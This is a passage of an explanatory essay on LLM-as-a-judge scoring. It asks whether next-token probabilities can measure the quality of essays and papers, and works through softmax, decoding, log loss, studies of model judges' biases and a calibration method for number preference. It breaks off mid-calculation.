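# Whether Next-Token Statistics Make a Language Model's Scores Unreliable as Measures of Quality

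## What happens when a language model is asked for a score?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. People use them to grade work as well as to write it. A teacher gives the model an essay, or a conference gives it a research paper, with instructions on what to look for, and the model returns an assessment. A model used this way is a *model judge*, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

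A language model produces a score the same way it produces any other text. If it prints a "4", that is because "4" had a high enough probability of coming next. Some writers conclude that such a score is only the most likely next text and measures nothing. Others reply that a good prediction of the score an expert would give can itself be a measurement. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know where the score comes from and what would make it a good one.

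### Where model judges work now

People who test AI systems use model judges because they are fast, and because correct answers to open-ended tasks are difficult and expensive to obtain, as Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. One current example is GDPval-AA v2.1, a test of 220 knowledge-work tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the systems' outputs in pairs, and the firm converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models behind its main index in August, the systems' scores rose slightly but their order stayed largely the same. The firm attributed the rise to better grading.

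The British company No More Marking uses a mix of human and AI judges to assess school pupils' writing. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) puts the total so far at nearly half a million pieces by pupils aged 5 to 16, most of them in England. The judges compare two pieces and decide which is better, without starting from a rubric, and the company combines many such decisions into a rank order and a set of scaled scores. Singapore's education ministry has a tool, Markly, that writes feedback on geography essays and can also grade them. An English teacher interviewed in Tushara's *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026) is piloting it in his own subject, but he leaves the grades switched off and grades the work himself at the end.

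Peer review of research has changed in a similar way. AAAI, a large AI conference, added a model to its reviewers for 2026, and it reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. The organisers planned to leave numerical scores and accept-or-reject decisions to people, so the model supplied only comments.

Some automatic markers work differently. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, marks writing with a text-scoring model trained on human marks for earlier scripts. NZQA distinguishes this model from a large language model such as ChatGPT. The dispute about next-token probabilities concerns language models.

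### From the prompt to the printed digit

Suppose a teacher pastes an essay into a prompt (the text that a user gives the model), adds "Rate this essay from 1 to 5", and ends with the word "Score:". Software first splits this text into *tokens*, the units that the model reads and writes. A token is a word, part of a word or a digit. Most English words are one token, but words in other languages are split into more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. A score from 1 to 5 is normally a single token, which makes it easy to study.

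The model then passes the tokens through a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) in many layers, and computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary. There is one for "4", one for "3", and one for "banana". These raw numbers are *logits*. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function with the name *softmax* converts them into probabilities:

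$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. The result is the *next-token distribution*, which gives the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far.

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit would not change them. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "all" $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely.

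The same comparison can sort texts into categories. To classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", the textbook compares the probability that the next word is "positive" with the probability that it is "negative". A rating from 1 to 5 works the same way, with five options. A little probability always goes to other tokens, such as an "I" that would begin a sentence, but listing the allowed answers in the prompt helps keep that amount small. Researchers who study scores usually exclude it by keeping only the tokens for the allowed scores and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

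Picking a digit from the list of probabilities is a separate step, called *decoding*, and whoever runs the model can choose how to do it. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt give the same token every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature*, $\tau$, adjusts how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens, by dividing every logit by $\tau$ before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

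Greedy decoding works badly for ordinary prose because the text comes out generic and repetitive. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes it as the typical way to get a verdict from a model judge. The user sees only the printed digit, not the rest of the distribution.

Many prompts ask for an explanation before the score. The model writes the explanation one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. When the model reaches "Score:", the probabilities of the digits therefore depend on both the essay and the explanation. If the model samples its tokens, two runs on the same essay can produce different explanations, and then different probabilities for the digits.

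### What training optimises

The weights that produce the logits come from training, and the first and largest stage is *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position they compare the model's next-token distribution with the token that actually follows. For scale, Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The quantity that pretraining reduces is the log loss,

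$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token}),$$

averaged over all positions in the text. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

One of the documents might be a pupil's essay with the teacher's grade at the end, where the model gives "4" a probability of 0.45 and "1" a probability of 0.02. The loss at that position is 0.80 if the teacher wrote a 4 and 3.91 if the teacher wrote a 1 (using natural logarithms). With the higher loss, the adjustment towards predicting the teacher's grade in similar contexts is stronger. Both sides of the dispute start from the fact that the formula has no term for the essay's quality, which affects the loss only so far as it helps to predict what the teacher wrote.

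*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it first on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the better one, and then on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. This changes which digits are probable after "Score:", but the model still uses softmax to convert logits into probabilities and selects each token from them.

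### Two essays with the same printed score

A made-up example shows how much a printed digit can leave out. A model judge reads two essays and gives these probabilities to the five possible scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Essay B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The *modal score* is the one with the highest probability. It is 4 for both essays, so greedy decoding prints a 4 twice and the essays tie. The *expected score* uses the whole row: multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. For essay A this gives

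$$1(0.02) + 2(0.08) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.45) + 5(0.15) = 3.63,$$

and for essay B the same sum gives 4.09. The distributions differ by almost half a point, and none of that difference reaches a user who sees only the two 4s.

Sampling often breaks the tie, but the result varies from run to run. Essay A gets a 3 in 30% of runs, and two runs on it give the same score about 32% of the time. If the judge scores each essay once, essay B scores higher in about half of all cases, the two tie in 30%, and essay A scores higher in the remaining 20%, although its expected score is lower. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the judge look far steadier, because essay A then gets a 4 in about 98% of runs, but the logits are unchanged.

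A user who cannot see the probabilities can still estimate the expected score by averaging many sampled scores. For essay A, the average of a hundred runs would usually be within 0.2 of 3.63. The calculation assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which rubrics seldom guarantee.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same point with two short stories that a judge rates from 1 to 5. Both stories have a modal score of 5, which is the digit the judge would print, but their expected scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so only the expected score ranks one above the other. The extra decimal places don't by themselves make the expected score a better guide to quality, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it usually matched human preferences more closely than the modal score did.

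### Four terms for judging the marks

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same work gets the same score when a person or model scores it again. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the quality its users think it measures. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on every pupil's result, so the marking is reliable, but the result would be a poor guide to how well the pupil writes. A model judge that gave every essay a 4 would be perfectly reliable, but its scores would carry no information about any of the essays. For the same reason, getting the same digit each time with greedy decoding is no evidence that the digit is right.

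Evidence that a model's scores are valid has to come from outside the model, and for essays it usually starts with human marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compare model marks with human marks on physics work and use "validity" to mean only agreement with a human reference. They caution that agreement with human marks cannot support a strong claim when those marks are unreliable.

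Agreement can also mean two things. *Distribution match* is how similar two sets of marks are in average and spread, regardless of which work received which mark. *Rank-order agreement* is how closely two markers agree when they rank the same pieces of work by quality. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that the two orders are almost unrelated.

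Yeadon and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with five essays. The human marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a second marker returns the same five numbers in reverse:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 2.83 |
| Second marker | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 2.83 |

The distribution match is perfect. For the rank correlation, take the difference $d$ between each essay's two ranks, which gives 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 (ignoring signs). The squares add up to 40, and with $n = 5$ essays

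$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{240}{120} = -1.$$

The weakest essay gets the top mark and the strongest gets the bottom one, but a report that gave only the average and spread of the marks would not show this.

The opposite fault is milder and easy to spot. A marker who takes two marks off every essay gets the average wrong but the order exactly right, with a rank correlation of 1, so that marker is as good as the human one for choosing the best essay. The harshness does matter when there is a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark is 15, essay 3 drops from 16 to 14 and fails.

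## If the score is only a likely continuation, can it still track quality?

Critics and defenders of model judges agree on how a model produces a score but disagree about what follows from it. The critics draw on several texts, none of which is mainly about scoring.

### The case against the score

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets the answer "Neil Armstrong". He argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that phrase, given the statistics of a vast amount of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. Someone who types "Twinkle twinkle" and gets "little star" has asked the same kind of question, even though that answer is a line from a nursery rhyme rather than a fact about the world. Shanahan concludes that the model itself is "not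 in the business of making judgements". On this view, a teacher who asks a model for a mark has really asked which number is most likely to follow an essay and a set of instructions.

Shanahan is describing the bare model, without the chat software around it. He adds in a footnote that a model trained further on human preferences is still a model of human text, only slightly altered. He wrote this in December 2022, and post-training has become much more extensive since then.

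*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can be less accurate when the correct answer is improbable text. The study gave five models a set of tasks, most of which a simple rule can solve. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when they were improbable strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding rule is the same in both cases. When GPT-4 had to reverse lists of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

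In one coded message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", a more likely word in that sentence. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are more common in text than the numbers around them.

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an output into two factors:

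$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. In rot-13, this should be enough to determine the answer, because only one message produces a given cipher text. But the model estimates the fit imprecisely, so several candidates remain plausible. The second factor, how common the candidate is in general, then makes the model more likely to choose the familiar sentence.

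The claim is that improbable answers are harder for language models, but not impossible. The experiments used simple prompts and models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, and the same group later ran similar tests on a model trained to reason in writing. The important result for critics of AI marking is that the general probability of an answer can influence a model even when it should be irrelevant.

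Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this way of thinking to judgment. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception through memory and reasoning to a final verdict that reflects a person's values, and compare each with a stage of a model's processing. At the last stage, they find that a model's judgment is "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context". They use the word *Epistemia* for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they have a judgment when nobody has judged anything. They do not expect larger models to fix this, because scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". Similarly, according to an essay in Scientific American, a model cannot tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one "except by analogy to prior linguistic patterns".

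Put together and applied to marking, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model produces a score by assigning probabilities to the next token, given the prompt.
2. Those probabilities come from training on what people wrote, and the training has no separate term for truth or quality.
3. How common an answer is can affect what the model prints, even where this has nothing to do with the right answer.
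4. The printed score is therefore a plausible continuation, in place of an evaluation that the model has not carried out.
5. So the score does not measure the quality of the work.

None of these texts states the conclusion about marks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest, but they also hold that Epistemia persists when a model's answers are accurate. If they are right, a teacher can't tell from its presence whether a model's marks are accurate. Their main fear is that people will stop evaluating for themselves. That could be a good reason to keep teachers marking essays, but it doesn't show that a score produced by prediction measures nothing.

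### An experiment with news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025) investigated how models reach their evaluations. They gave six models the text of news outlets' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. They set the temperature to 0 and included no examples or definition of "reliable" in the prompt.

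The main comparison was with NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sites on editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the 2,286 English-language outlets in the final sample as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models agreed with it on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini classified 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

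Those figures rule out one version of the critics' claim, that the model gives the most common answer regardless of the home page. A model that did so would agree with NewsGuard on 52% of the outlets. Llama 4 Maverick would agree on about 75% of the whole sample even if its agreement on unreliable outlets were the lowest reported, so its verdicts depended on the outlet.

A second set of expert ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the outlets and had a middle category. The models often matched these ratings more than 90% of the time at the two extremes. They differed on outlets of medium credibility, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three-quarters of those as unreliable.

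Among outlets that NewsGuard rated as reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think the likely cause is that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, rather than that the models have partisan preferences. A model would then penalise legitimate outlets whose vocabulary overlaps with that of conspiracy sites.

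To see what the verdicts were based on, the researchers had each model list three kinds of keywords: words that explained its verdict, words from the home page that it treated as decisive, and words that summarised the content. For unreliable outlets, the explanations included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the decisive words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable outlets, the models listed words about neutrality and transparency, and two models often listed "local news". The summary keywords differed much less between the two groups, which suggests that the outlets covered similar topics in different ways.

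This is weak evidence that the words caused the verdicts. A model that had examined an outlet carefully would also write "conspiracy" beside a site that spreads conspiracy theories. The keywords come from the same response as the verdict, so they may explain it only after the fact. A stronger test would change the words on a page without changing the outlet's reliability, for example by removing the politicians' names and asking the model for a new verdict.

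Another result gives the critics more support. The models' verdicts were nearly as good when the researchers gave them only an outlet's web address. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive classifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Gemini scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with the address alone, while GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their agreement with experts without reading anything on the site.

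A model can only do this by drawing on what its training data contained about the outlet or its name. An outlet's reputation is real evidence about its reliability, but recalling it is different from assessing the page itself. This result may not carry over to school marking, because an unknown pupil has no reputation to recall, but it could apply to research papers with famous names at the top.

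Finally, Loru and colleagues compared a model with people. Fifty Italian-speaking adults without training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and rated news sites after reading each site's home page and up to two articles. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The researchers could compare the two groups on 27 outlets. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but were less accurate on the reliable ones, and they rejected 77% of the outlets the people accepted.

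Both the people and the agents usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about who owns the site, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. By their stated criteria, the people relied on style more than the agents did. Loru and colleagues suggest that the people's concern for accuracy probably reflects deliberate reasoning, while the agents' reflects learned associations between words. The rankings are not evidence of this difference, since both groups put accuracy first. They also don't show whether the agents applied their criteria, because the agents chose them before reading the site.

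The paper's abstract says that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", and the data support that wording. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that models do operate this way. The experiments show substantial agreement with experts, a systematic error against one group of outlets, and verdicts that depended very little on the content, but they don't establish which process produced these results.

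### Two meanings of "likely"

The word "likely" in the critics' argument can mean two things. A score of 4 may be likely because 4 is a common mark overall, or because this essay has the features of essays that get a 4. With $s$ for the score and $w$ for the work, the first is $p(s)$ and the second is $p(s \mid w)$. A score that depended only on $p(s)$ would be the same for every essay, so it would measure nothing. But a model's next-token distribution is conditioned on the prompt, which contains the essay. The context in Quattrociocchi and colleagues' phrase "conditioned on context" therefore includes the essay.

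McCoy and colleagues' version of Bayes' rule shows how the two are related:

$$p(s \mid w) \propto p(w \mid s) \times p(s).$$

Suppose that teachers give a 4 ten times as often as a 2, and an essay has faults that are 30 times as common in essays marked 2 as in essays marked 4. Multiplying the two ratios makes a 2 three times as likely as a 4, even though 4 is the more common mark overall. If the model picks up the faults poorly and treats them as only 5 times as common in essays marked 2, a 4 becomes twice as likely as a 2, and the model gives the 4. This is another form of the cipher error. It would push scores towards common numbers, but the scores would still depend on the work.

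The cipher experiment itself supports this reading, because GPT-4's output depended on the input as well as on which text is common. GPT-4 correctly decoded strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" 13% of the time, and a model that only printed probable text would never produce them.

### Why predicting the mark can mean tracking quality

Training leads a model to track quality only where doing so helps it predict the next token. When that token is the grade an expert gave an essay, the essay's content helps predict it.

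Take one kind of essay, $w$, and let $p(s \mid w)$ be the share of experts who would give it each score. The model assigns its own probabilities, $q(s \mid w)$. Averaged over many experts, the log loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_s p(s \mid w)\log q(s \mid w).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum p \log p$ splits this into two parts:

$$L(q) = -\sum_s p(s \mid w)\log p(s \mid w) \;+\; \sum_s p(s \mid w)\log\frac{p(s \mid w)}{q(s \mid w)}.$$

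The first part is the *entropy* of the experts' marks. It depends on how much the experts disagree, and the model cannot change it. The second part, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts'. It can never be negative. Since $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$\sum_s p\log\frac{p}{q} = -\sum_s p\log\frac{q}{p} \;\ge\; -\sum_s p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right) = \sum_s p-\sum_s q = 0.$$

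The two sides are equal only when $q = p$ for every score. So the average loss is smallest when the model gives each score the same probability that an expert would give this essay that score. This holds for every essay, so if experts score different essays differently, a model that ignores the essay cannot reach the minimum.

A simple case shows the size of the penalty. Half the essays are strong and half are weak, and experts give only 4s and 2s. Eighty percent of experts give a strong essay a 4, and the same share give a weak essay a 2. The table compares the probability that three models give to each essay's usual mark.

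| Model | Probability of the usual mark | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the essay | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Matches the experts | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Is almost certain of the usual mark | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The almost certain model does worst, because one expert in five disagrees and each disagreement adds a large penalty to its loss. Training on log loss therefore pushes a model towards the experts' distribution of marks, including their disagreement.

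The link to quality comes from the experts' marks. The matching model has an expected score of 3.6 for a strong essay ($0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2$) and 2.4 for a weak one, while the model that ignores the essay has an expected score of 3 for both. More generally, a perfect predictor's expected score equals the average mark that experts would give. If experts on average give better work higher marks, ranking essays by that expected score puts them in order of quality, even if the model has no concept of quality and no intention to judge.

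Such a predictor could rank essays better than a single expert. If one expert marks a strong essay and another marks a weak one, the strong essay scores higher 64% of the time, the two tie 32% of the time, and the weak one scores higher 4% of the time. The matching model's expected scores put them in the right order every time. Shanahan makes a related point in his original paper. He writes that a language model models text produced collectively by an enormous population rather than imitating an average person, so it can show wisdom-of-the-crowd effects and draw on expertise in many fields.

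### What the reply takes for granted

The derivation concerns a perfect predictor of experts' marks, and real models may be far from that. The training text has to contain relevant marks. Exam boards publish some sample answers with grades, and some conferences publish reviews with scores, but most essays on the web have no mark attached. A model can still learn from written criticism and from discussions of what makes work good, though the proof doesn't show how well that will transfer. Even where marks exist, they make up a tiny part of the loss. In the example, a model that goes from ignoring the essay to matching the experts lowers the loss on one token by 0.19. Averaged over a 500-word essay of roughly 500 tokens, that is a reduction of about 0.0004, so training may stop well short of the minimum identified in the proof.

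The experts also have to track quality. If they all reward length or a confident tone, a model that predicts their marks perfectly will too. Averaging their marks removes individual quirks but keeps the biases they share. A model trained on published marks might also learn the habits of markers a school wouldn't choose, such as people rating stories on a fan site. The prompt can steer the model towards stricter markers if the training text included enough of them.

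The hardest requirement is that the model should have learned the relation between quality and marks, rather than relying on something correlated with quality. In Shanahan's example, a model that takes images may output "dog" for a picture of a dog because there is a kennel in the background, and it will then output "dog" when given a picture of an empty kennel. A model that marks essays might rely on correct spelling in the same way. If pupils who spell well also tend to argue well, it would predict marks quite accurately, but its scores would go wrong once every pupil had a spelling checker. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns average loss over essays like those in the training text, and a model can do nearly as well on those by relying on a correlate as by tracking quality. This may be what happened with the right-leaning outlets in Loru and colleagues' study.

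After post-training, a model no longer simply minimises log loss on human text. Its scores might end up closer to expert marks or further away, and we cannot derive which from the mathematics.

### What goes on inside the model

Some philosophers object to an earlier step in the critics' argument, the inference from how a model was trained to what it computes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) accept that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but argue that it may learn to do so anyway because this helps it predict text.

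Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues with the board game Othello. They trained a model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a model. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model had been trained only to predict the next move, but it contained information about the whole board.

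A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Goldstein and Levinstein respond by citing other interpretability studies, in which a model's outputs depend on its internal representations. They conclude that the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

A critic can accept this evidence and still question whether it extends to marking. In Othello, a single board position explains which moves are legal, and the training games follow the rules exactly. Essay marks are noisy, experts disagree about what good writing is, and several surface features predict the marks fairly well. Since a model can learn to represent a board, next-token training doesn't rule out a representation of quality. But we need evidence from marking tasks to tell whether a given model has one and whether it affects the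 printed score.

### Measuring without judging

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) concede that a model does not judge but deny that this matters. They share Quattrociocchi and colleagues' worry that people will accept fluent answers in place of inquiry, but they reject the underlying comparison between people and models. They argue that it compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes with a bare model, without the data sources, software and human reviewers that surround it in use. People on their own also confuse correlation with cause and express more confidence than they should. Much of the reliability of human knowledge comes from written records, replication and review.

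Cabitza and Colombo point out that telescopes and statistical procedures are indispensable to science, even though a telescope does not see as an astronomer does and a statistical procedure does not understand its variables. Scientists can rely on them because there are rules for what goes in, checks on what comes out, and someone responsible for interpreting the result. Cabitza and Colombo want the same safeguards for language models. They compare a doctor who consults a general chatbot with one whose system runs on the same model but retrieves the relevant clinical guideline, shows where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to sign off on each claim. Both systems may generate text in the same way, but the second gives the doctor a way to catch errors.

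The comparison with a telescope shows that measurement does not require a mind, but not that a model judge works as an instrument. Optics explains why the image in a telescope depends on the star, and an astronomer can work out when the image will mislead. No comparable theory explains why a model's score of 4 depends on an essay's argument, or predicts which essays it will misjudge. Users have to find this out by testing the judge, and a good result on physics answers may be little evidence of how it will do on poems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that sources and tools around a model can make its answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible for them. A teacher who countersigns a hundred marks without reading the essays has not checked those marks.

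### Shanahan's own clarification

Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) also removes some of the support his earlier paper gave the critics' argument. He writes that readers had more than once taken the earlier paper to say that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs, a position he does not endorse. He regrets some of his phrasing and now says it would have been better to write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction than that they can be "reduced to" it. The earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief", and he thinks less caution is needed as developers give a system images, tools or a body.

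Even without the word "just", a real limitation remains. Shanahan gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can look and then change their answer, but a simple chatbot cannot. A critic can fairly say that some marking has the same limitation. It matters most when quality depends on facts outside the text. A research paper, for example, may report an experiment that never took place. A judge that has only the text can at best notice that the numbers look odd, while a human reviewer can ask for the data. But most of what an examiner needs to mark a pupil's essay is on the page, and the examiner doesn't usually check anything else either.

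### Questions that experiments can answer

A school or conference can find out what a model's scores depend on, even though whether its output deserves the word "judgment" may stay open for a long time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call for tests in which the usual correlations no longer hold, and there are several ways to run such tests in marking.

Researchers can test whether a judge favors particular numbers by keeping the work the same and changing the scale or the labels for the scores. They can also give the judge work of very different quality and see whether it keeps returning the same few digits.

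Researchers can test whether the score depends on how predictable the text is by rewording an essay so that the model assigns it a higher or lower probability, while experts confirm that its quality has not changed. If the score changes, the rewording caused it. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had little effect on most of their tasks, but they did not test marking.

Researchers can test whether a score tracks an essay's quality by damaging the argument while keeping the prose fluent, or by comparing the model's ranking with those of several experts on essays the model has not seen before. A score can respond to several features of an essay at once, so the experiments have to measure how much each one affects it.

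## Do models favour certain numbers whatever they are marking?

*Number preference* is a tendency to give certain scores regardless of the quality of the work. If a judge gives 60% of essays a 4, it may have this tendency, or 60% of the essays may deserve a 4. The scores alone don't show which is true.

The habit is easy to see on unusual scales. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Doyun Kim, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark the same 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 79% of them the top mark. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common mark was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of the answers. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the most common mark was 100 in the first case and 80 in the second. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused much less trouble, because the judge often gave a 2.0, which is close to the top. The judge seems to have rated most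 answers highly each time and then chosen a round number without adjusting it to the scale.

Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale, and the researchers don't know the mechanism behind the effect. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar cluster of scores around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. The cluster was weaker or absent before post-training, and changing the score range could reduce it.

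### Measuring the preference with random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure a model's preference for certain numbers without giving it any work to mark. A model asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 5 should give each digit a probability of 0.2. They reasoned that any departure from 0.2 is the model's own preference and can be subtracted when the model marks real work.

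They started with 100 paraphrases of the request for a random number and kept the ten that were most predictable as text. For each one they read off the model's probabilities for the allowed digits, rescaled them to add up to 1, and averaged the results to get $P_{\text{random}}(y)$, where $y$ is a score. With $U(y)$ for the uniform distribution, the correction for each score is

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y).$$

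The term $B(y)$ is positive for digits that the model outputs too rarely and negative for those it outputs too often. When the model marks a piece of work, the method adds $\lambda B(y)$ to the logit of each score $y$ before the softmax, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from values between 0.1 and 1 by checking which worked best on a set of human-marked examples, so the method still needs some human marks.

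One version of the test asked only for a random number, and the other put the marking instructions before that request to check whether the preference depends on the task. It does, because the instructions considerably changed the distribution of random numbers. Changing the range of allowed scores also changed it considerably. When asked only for a random number, Llama tended towards the highest scores, while Qwen and Mistral often picked 1.

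The experiment used five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the coherence of news summaries, and the similarity and relatedness of pairs of sentences. The final score was always the expected score. The table gives the average rank correlation with human marks, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No correction | Bare random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions | Contextual calibration |
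|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Summaries | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

Contextual calibration, an older method, gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting distribution as the model's bias towards certain numbers. It did better than random numbers on two of the four tasks.

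The large gain on sentence similarity came mostly from one model. Llama's correlation rose from 7.45 to 47.0, while the other four models gained about 2 points on average. The gains on summaries were more even. Four of the five models improved by 2.6 to 7.2 points, and Mistral fell slightly. The correction also brought the summary scores closer to the human ones, cutting the mean squared error from 2.15 to 1.02.

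The correction barely helped on answer quality. The human marks ran from 0 to 4, and higher marks were more common. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3. But they did not favour 3 when picking numbers at random, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. These models favoured different numbers when marking than when picking at random, which is a problem for the whole approach.

### The correction applied to essay A

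Essay A, from the made-up example earlier, has a modal score of 4 and an expected score of 3.63. Suppose the same judge, asked for random numbers from 1 to 5, gives the probabilities in the second row below. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), adding $B(y)$ to the logits has the same effect as dividing each of the essay's probabilities by the matching random-number probability, then rescaling so they add up to 1. The uniform distribution cancels out because it is the same for every score.

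| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A before | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Random numbers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correction $B(y)$ | 1.39 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| First row ÷ second row | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Essay A after | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The modal score goes up from 4 to 5, but the expected score goes down:

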